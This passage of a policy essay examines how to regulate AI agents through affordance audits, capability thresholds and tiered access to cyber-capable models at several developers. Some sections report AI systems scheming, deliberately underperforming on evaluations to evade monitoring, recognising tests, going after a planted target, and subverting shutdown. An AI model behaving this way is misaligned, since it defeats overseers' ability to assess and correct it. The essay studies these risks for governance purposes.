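*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a framework for governing AI agents that distinguishes affordances from capabilities differently. Affordances are the agent's components and design, such as its underlying model, tools, memory and access controls. Capabilities include running code and changing an agent's permissions. The paper recommends analysing agents by capability because this gives a fuller picture than a list of tools. This approach has some merit, since a web browser, a program that installs software and an email account could each connect the coding agent to the outside world, and someone who assessed them separately might miss what they have in common. But the two frameworks classify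 some of the same things in opposite ways, so a law that used either term would have to define it.

### Whether anyone could audit every change

The main rule covers changes to tools, scaffolding, guardrails, distribution and the method of training. If 200 teams in a company use AI agents, and each team changes its agent's tools or access once a week, the company makes 10,400 changes a year. If an auditor could review one change a day and worked 220 days a year, the company would need about 47 auditors to review them all. A large developer could afford that many, but a day is very little time for a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations, and every team would have to wait for approval.

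Users make even more changes. iFlow CLI, the software that runs ROME, lets them rewrite the system prompt, define their own workflows and add their own tools and sub-agents. The developer doesn't propose these changes and may never learn of them.

Under the framework's principle of proportionality, the amount of auditing should increase with both a system's capabilities and its affordances. A weak system given a calculator would need almost no auditing, while a highly capable one given internet access would need a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest that a deployment audit should consider whether users will be able to fine-tune the system, change its system prompt or replace its database. The auditor can then approve or reject the range of changes users may make, without examining each one.

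The same approach could work inside a company. An auditor might approve any combination of tools in a sandbox with no network access, and require a new review only when a team wants to connect the agent to something outside it. This would greatly reduce the number of audits, but the approach relies on the sandbox being as secure as the auditor believes.

The 2023 paper's principle of proportionality does not specify how large a change must be to require a full audit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the EU AI Act, is more specific. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, lists affordances among the possible sources of serious risk, and provides for two levels of assessment.

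The lighter level consists of quick evaluations, such as automated tests, at points the company chooses in advance, which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The company must do a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, and also when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A material change in the model's affordances, such as access to more tools, is one example of such grounds. The company does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

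This answers much of the objection, because minor changes need no full assessment, but the company itself has to decide which changes are material. The timing requirement is also weaker than in the 2023 proposal. A company must finish the assessment before offering a deliberately changed model on the market. For other changes, it has a reasonable time after learning that an update is needed, so an agent could receive new access inside the company before the assessment is complete.

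Another possibility is to assess the whole company at regular intervals. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a trial of this method and calls it much more promising, for risks from misaligned AI, than assessing a single model at public release. This method avoids having to decide what counts as a change, and it lets assessors consider all of a company's agents together. But a team could give an agent dangerous access the day after the assessors leave, so some changes would still need approval when they happen. Either method also requires someone to notice changes a developer fails to report.

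### How later work has used the framework

Apollo Research has since developed the idea of auditing training itself. Its July 2026 post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, proposes that outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A model might reveal such goals partway through training and later learn to conceal them, in which case tests of the finished model would find nothing. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

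These assessments could run alongside training without delaying a release. But outsiders would see some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and no one yet knows how to test properly for scheming. The post suggests starting with a fixed set of tests that the developer runs on its own checkpoints. Apollo Research intends to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in their adoption. A rule based on affordances alone could miss scheming, because a model could learn to deceive its developers in a well-isolated sandbox, where an auditor of affordances would find nothing wrong.

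Other work at Apollo Research has taken the opposite direction, concentrating on affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to prevent people from losing control of AI systems. Stix and colleagues would ideally base safeguards on capabilities and propensities, but they find that researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter, what they consist of, or what level of them would be dangerous. They therefore focus on what a company or government can control today.

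They use the 2023 definition of affordances and add the concepts of deployment context and permissions. The deployment context is the task and the place where the system does it. Copying old documents for an army is a different context from helping the same army choose targets. Permissions are what the system has authority to do with its affordances. For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish any. Permissions are useful for the coding agent too, since a company could let it read the whole codebase but change only one folder.

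Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires each affordance, considering every action the affordance would make possible, and using permissions to limit it. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) applies this method to an AI system that handles classified notes. It starts with the wrong answers to a multiple-choice test, identifies which affordances and permissions the system would need to act on each one, and restricts those while preserving the system's ability to carry out the right answer. One resulting restriction forbids the system from summarising any line without a classification label.

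The method works best when the task is narrow and the possible mistakes are known, and neither is true of a general-purpose agent. Stix and colleagues also see two longer-term problems with restricting affordances. The restrictions make a system less useful, so commercial and military competition will push organisations to relax them. And a much more capable system might persuade people to give it more access or find its own way around the limits. A regulator therefore can't tell how well a restriction will hold without knowing something about what the restricted model can do.

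## Regulating what a model can do, whatever stage it has reached

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. In principle, it applies equally to a partly trained model, a model that only employees use and a model on the market. It also covers what the model could do with suitable tools, even if it doesn't have them yet.

Companies adopted such thresholds before any law required them. METR, which proposed this kind of safety policy in 2023, counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the 12 policies set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eight included conditions for halting a model's development.

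### From a harmful outcome to a safeguard

Setting a threshold takes five steps. The developer first names a harmful outcome, then states the ability that would make it feasible. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, does this by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Google calls the result a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that may appear at lower levels of ability.

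The developer next chooses tests for that ability and sets a margin, because a model may improve between rounds of testing. Google's margin is a set of "alert thresholds", meant to warn when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Finally, the developer decides which safeguards will follow for security, internal use and release.

The wording of the second step largely determines the fifth. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can develop a new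 weapon of this kind. At the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends safeguards that would stop individuals and small teams from misusing or stealing the model. At the higher one, it recommends safeguards that would also stop well-resourced groups, which requires much stronger security.

A threshold also needs a baseline, since "significant help" means help compared with something. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its higher threshold. A fixed date stops the threshold from rising as dangerous help becomes more common. Google uses a comparison that changes over time, at a later point. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards,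 it may judge that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

### How OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model in August 2026 show the steps in practice. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

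OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of results. While still uncertain, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

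Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In work led by human experts, it also produced an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

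On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and released it two days later with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities restricted. The threshold refers to "many" systems, while the expert-led tests that OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge that success on these targets would carry over to others. Even a carefully worded threshold leaves room for this kind of discretion, which OpenAI used cautiously in this case.

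The safeguards required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show conclusively within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

### Which safeguards apply before release

The three companies' policies differ in how much they require before the public receives a model.

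| Threshold | Before public release | At public release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security controls during development | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | Such safeguards during development too, even if no release is planned | The same standard |
| Google, misuse | Adequate security for the weights | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
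| Google, AI research | Adequate security, plus safeguards for high-risk internal use | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Security controls | Filters, access controls and continued searches for ways around them |
| Anthropic, automated research | Logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for problems | Systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and published risk reports |

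Google's two rows differ because the harms happen in different places. A criminal usually needs access to a model to misuse it, so the main danger comes with release or theft. But a model can speed up AI research without leaving the company, so Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal use of such models, though not for their further development.

A threshold can apply at every stage only if someone tests the model at every stage. Google commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It also checks some versions during development, but only "as appropriate". Employees could therefore use a model for some time before anyone established that it had reached a misuse threshold. Google may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

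Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that covers some internal models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This informs outsiders about a model they can't use. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination, and the model may already be in use by then.

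One of Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds combines the capability approach with the rule about affordances that Sharkey and colleagues proposed. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access.

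### Earlier abilities as a warning to government

Even a good threshold gives people outside the company little warning if they hear about a model only after it has crossed that threshold. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research proposed reporting earlier signs, which they call precursory capabilities. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes them as smaller "but for" components, meaning that a model could not do something much more dangerous without them. Pistillo and Stix would arrange these capabilities in zones that lead from basic abilities to unacceptable risk.

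Under the proposal, a developer would report a precursory capability as soon as it identified one, before releasing the model. It would report to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or to a similar body such as the EU's AI Office. Information from a more dangerous zone would get stronger protection, and an institute could classify it as secret. Institutes would also warn each other, provided the recipient could keep the information secure. Companies could use the same zones as triggers for their own safeguards. Formal standards bodies might eventually define the zones, after initial work by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

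In cybersecurity, a simple series of abilities might run from recognising a known flaw, to writing an attack that exploits it, to finding unknown flaws, to combining several of them without help. ExploitBench measures the second, and OpenAI's Critical level lies at the far end. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. A report at the High level would therefore have given government about six months' notice, and a report about an earlier skill perhaps more.

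"But for" skills are more useful for ruling out danger than for predicting it. If an attack requires skill A, a model without A can't carry it out, but a model with A may be very close to being able to or still far from it. Most hacking requires reading computer code, for example, but a report each time a model could read code wouldn't help an institute judge how close that model was to hacking. The taxonomy could also be wrong about which skills are necessary, because a model might reach the same result by a route the taxonomy doesn't list.

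### A ban that begins in development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would attach a much stronger consequence to capability by banning anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligent system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill they announced on 3 September 2026, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The news site Common Dreams reported that the ban would also cover programs able to subvert shutdown commands.

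The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the United States would seek international agreements to prevent its development elsewhere. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text and that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

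A ban on developing a capability is hard to enforce at the threshold itself, because a developer may learn that a model has the capability only after training it. This gives lawmakers a reason to act on earlier signs. Reason magazine reported in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the Sanders bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits. For Pistillo and Stix, reaching a precursor would instead lead to a report and perhaps to stronger safeguards. A false alarm would then cause some paperwork and delay, whereas under the bill it could make a useful model illegal, so the bill's definitions would have to be much more precise.

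The sponsors are less precise in their summary. They don't say which tasks count, or whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert. The phrase about easy modification is sensible because it prevents a developer from escaping the ban by leaving out a final round of fine-tuning or some scaffolding. But it also requires a regulator to judge what someone could add to a model, which is the hardest part of capability testing.

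### Tests that miss an ability

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities so that testers can measure them. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially understated its models' abilities, and began tracking such gaps. It gave no figure for how much the missing techniques would have changed the scores.

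Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Yang and colleagues' web agent also did much better with four tries at each task than with one. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has succeeded, while a novice with 20 different sets of laboratory instructions may not know which to follow.

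Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers, which was OpenAI's concern about ExploitBench. This error leads to unnecessary safeguards, while understating a model's ability leaves a dangerous model without enough of them.

Watching people use a model can reveal what a test missed. When assessing automated AI research, Google may consider how much its models are speeding up its own work, since it doesn't expect anyone else to try harder to use them for this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests. The failures concerned how the model behaved, so they are only indirect evidence that tests can miss abilities. OpenAI also found them only after employees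 had begun using the model, which is late for a safeguard meant to come before use.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This is evidence that the model can do so when pushed, but only weak evidence about whether it does so unprompted.

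The possibility that a model recognises a test makes good results harder to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from very hard hacking tasks and added a tempting target in the surrounding security systems. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result shows a great improvement in behaviour if it took the situation to be real, but is much weaker evidence of improvement if it recognised the trap.

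Anthropic accepts that models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gives this as a reason it can't guarantee the safety of its future systems. Apollo Research has since argued that evaluators need deeper access to models' internal workings. With that access, they could look for signs that a model is treating a task as a test, which its answers alone might not reveal.

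### Thresholds that change as models approach them

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The policy has changed a good deal since then, most clearly in its threshold for automated AI research.

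In March 2025, Anthropic divided this threshold into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research. Its threshold is reached if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research contributes to a doubling in the pace of progress.

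Anthropic defines that doubling with an example in which, in a normal year, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would mean two normal years' growth in one year, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026, Anthropic revised this test again to make clear that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved difficult to define in practice.

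The new policy also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them.

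The episode shows that a company can remove a trigger when it is struggling to show that its models fall below it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, but no regulator has to agree. This doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid a duty. It published each change, gave reasons, and released a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged the model to be below the old threshold.

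A revision can also make a policy stricter. Eleven days after first saying that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI announced planned changes to its Preparedness Framework that would extend safeguards across training. A law that froze every threshold would prevent such improvements. Lawmakers could instead let a developer tighten a threshold at once but require outside approval to loosen one.

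### Margins, stated assumptions and safety cases

A safety margin allows for some error in the tests. Anthropic's first policy called for tests to show that a model would remain below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. A developer that tested again after every fourfold increase would still have a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times when the next test was due. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't support confident predictions about it. The new policy replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the model.

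Such estimates are easier to check if the developer states its assumptions. Tests can't prove that a model is unable to carry out an attack, but a developer can report that the model failed in 50 attempts with specific tools and a specific amount of inference compute. Others can repeat that test, and its result is out of date once better tools appear. Anthropic's 2024 policy required testers to match the effort they expected from a real attacker, and Google tries to test with the scaffolding and inference compute that people are likely to use.

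A safety case brings this evidence together. In it, the developer must show that a model is safe enough, and finding no danger is not sufficient by itself. Google uses safety cases when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI says safety cases for training runs should cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

For less capable models, the developer can simply argue that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. As models improve, the developer has to rely more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how the model tends to behave. Anthropic points out that when research is highly automated, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and a deceptive system could manipulate it.

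How demanding a safety case is also depends on who judges it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the company's trust asks for a review. Otherwise, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can decide without an outside reviewer.

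## Regulating who may use a model, and how

Anthropic sells one model under two names, according to its document *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Vetted organisations can use the same model as Claude Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity and biology research. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

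A capability threshold alone can't distinguish these two products, but an access rule can, because it regulates who may use a model, what they receive and when, and under what checks. In Sharkey and colleagues' framework, these choices help determine a system's affordances.

### Six levels of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places systems announced between 2018 and 2022 at six levels of release, more than the two, open and closed, that people often use.

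| Level | What outsiders receive | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the system exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | Whether and when to take the next step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Answers through a website or app | Filters, monitoring and accounts | Midjourney |
| Cloud or programming interface | Answers for use in other software, and sometimes fine-tuning | The same, plus limits on the rate of use | GPT-3 |
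| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Who may download them, at best | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Almost nothing | BLOOM |

Outsiders can study a more open system more thoroughly, but its developer has less power to prevent misuse. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also warns that closed development concentrates power in the few organisations that can afford it.

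The levels combine several decisions that a law would need to separate. Staged release describes timing, while the other levels mostly describe what people receive. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, but the model would count as downloadable today. Developers can also choose who gets access to a hosted, cloud-based or downloadable model, which Solaiman calls gating.

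*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that making a model available doesn't make it accessible. It divides access into resourcing (whether people can afford to run the model), technical usability (whether they have the interface and skills to use it) and utility (whether it works in their language, for example). Anyone who accepted the licence could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at full precision with its longest inputs took about 12 specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each, or $300,000 before the cost of servers. Conversely, a simple app can let people with no technical skill use an open image generator. Such apps have widened access considerably without the developer releasing anything new, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that people have used them to make sexual images of others without consent.

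The depth of access matters too. A user who can fine-tune a model, rather than only query it, may remove its safeguards, even by accident and even if the developer keeps the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and often its weights. A rule that required only "researcher access" would therefore leave open the most important question, which is how deep that access must be.

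### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed a way for developers to let people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer keeps the model file on its own servers, and people use the model remotely, within limits the developer sets.

Regulating the use of a model requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Unlike removing medical text from the training data, this leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes. Use controls are easy to defeat without modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from retraining the model to remove its limits or training a copy on its answers.

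Shevlane argues that developers can't achieve the same result as structured access by publishing a model and withholding some of the details. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane doesn't count the release of GPT-2 as structured access either. OpenAI released the smaller versions first because they seemed less open to misuse, but they were also worse at harmless tasks, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

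OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3's original programming interface, such as extracting keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and considered the rest case by case. It could see what customers did, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

### Who got access to the strongest cyber models in 2026

Anthropic applied this approach to a much more dangerous ability in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could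 use the model for defensive work and shared up to $100 million in credits.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

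Anthropic later replaced this single list with three levels, which it announced in October in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives their conditions. OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The table gives Anthropic's levels as of October and those that OpenAI listed for its GPT-5.5 models.

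| Level | Who can get it | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | Anyone | General use, with most cyber work blocked |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that pass checks | Monitoring, responding to attacks, analysing malicious software |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Includes the Glasswing members | Work that needs the fewest blocks, under the strictest checks |
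| OpenAI, standard GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Reviewing and repairing code |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Confirming flaws, analysing malicious software |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Users with stronger verification and separate approval | Writing attacks and testing defences with permission |

Anthropic also offered some people a narrower product. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a version that gives users only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a suggested repair, and refuses to carry out attacks. With these limits, the developer can admit more people with less vetting.

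### What a law could require at each step

These programmes are voluntary, but they suggest what a legal duty might contain. Before granting access, a developer would check who the applicant is and what they intend to do, with stricter checks for more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, may not pass their access to others, and can't obtain GPT-5.5-Cyber just by paying. An identity check doesn't help if a criminal takes over a verified account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, from September 2026, individuals who didn't secure their accounts with a hardware-backed key would drop back to standard models. OpenAI still acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

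Once people have access, the developer would keep logs and look for misuse. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for Mythos models. Retaining this data creates a risk, since a record of unrepaired flaws in a hospital's network would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic plans a system that stores the records on the customer's infrastructure and monitors them there automatically. Until that system is ready, some customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic will not retain their data can continue under that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

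Staged expansion would need a real decision between stages about whether to continue. Solaiman notes that stages have no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, sometimes years. A law could require the developer to state in advance what evidence would justify admitting the next group, then let a regulator or outside reviewer check that evidence.

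Anthropic's release of Fable 5 shows why this would be useful. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards robust enough to allow general access to Mythos-level abilities. Within two months it had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards. The safeguards may well have improved enough by then, but Anthropic made that judgment itself.

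Anthropic has also used this discretion to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company had already taken. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on release, which says that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse filters. It had found them "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. The pause applied only to general release, so Anthropic didn't have to withdraw its models from vetted defenders. A rule with a single checkpoint at release wouldn't obviously allow for this distinction between general release and vetted access.

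The developer would also need the power to withdraw access. In 2026, the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The suspension would have achieved much less if customers had held the weights instead of using the models through a service. But defenders who rely on a hosted model can lose it without having done anything wrong, and foreign defenders' access may depend on a decision in Washington.

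### Open weights as a separate decision

Publishing the weights gives up most of these controls, including monitoring. Hosting sites can take the files down, but this only makes new copies harder to find. Giving the weights only to selected people is unreliable too, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Shevlane describes technical protections such as encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, or a model altered so that any further training ruins it. He calls such efforts "an uphill struggle", since the user controls the computer. A law should therefore treat publishing the weights as a new decision, even if the hosted version has been safe for a year, because that year's evidence came from a model with filters, logs and accounts that the developer could close. Tests for open weights would need to remove the filters, allow fine-tuning and include a margin for better tools in the future.

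Releasing a model's weights can still be justified. Solaiman and colleagues list several advantages of running a model locally: sensitive data stays private, the version doesn't change without notice, and users can adapt the model freely. For a weak model, these benefits could easily outweigh the risks. The decision to release weights requires more evidence than a hosted release mainly because nobody can reverse it.

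### Large firms, independent researchers and stolen weights

Access rules tend to favour large organisations, which have more users to protect and more staff to fill in applications. Glasswing made this almost inevitable by choosing organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations admitted by June amounted to at most about 0.1% of that number.

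Lower prices and free scans are partial remedies. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview after the credits ran out. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. These projects can benefit from the models' abilities without direct access to them, though they still depend on what Anthropic chooses to offer.

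Shevlane responds to the broader complaint about power by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that open release doesn't distribute power in the way people assume. Releasing the weights lets everyone use a model freely, but gives no one a say in how others use it. Those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most from open release. This is a good reason to put access decisions under public rules, but a weaker defence of programmes in which companies still make those decisions.

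Anthropic gives Red Team Access only to organisations, which excludes researchers who test defences on their own. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being refused as an individual, with support staff unable to escalate the case. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates why applicants need reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Solaiman and colleagues add that developers who admit only experts in priority areas may miss contributions they didn't foresee.

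A law could require a minimum level of access for qualified researchers. They wouldn't always need the weights. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Anthropic has gone further for a few evaluators. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic selected these organisations, so their deep access helps with outside scrutiny more than it helps independent researchers who are excluded.

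Rules on who may use a model need to include a security standard, because anyone who stole the weights could bypass every check on customers. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Hosting reduces this risk because 200 customers can use a model without each holding a copy. The developer still has to protect its own copies, and the model also has to be secure on any outside cloud service that offers it, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft's did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that better security for model weights was one of Amodei's reasons for delaying Anthropic's next training run.

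Even perfect security would only delay wider access to a model's capabilities if other developers soon built similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to do so within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. By June, Glasswing's initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and repairing them had become the bottleneck. In October it admitted that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

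Checks on customers also don't cover a developer's own staff or the AI agents they run. A fully closed model is the easiest to control on Solaiman's gradient, yet hundreds of employees may use it every day with access that no customer would get.

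## The case for regulating use inside the developer before release

Developers usually decide for themselves whether a new model is ready for their own staff to use. Some researchers want regulators to take this decision as seriously as a public release, because an unreleased model can harm people without access to it.

### Dangers that don't depend on customers

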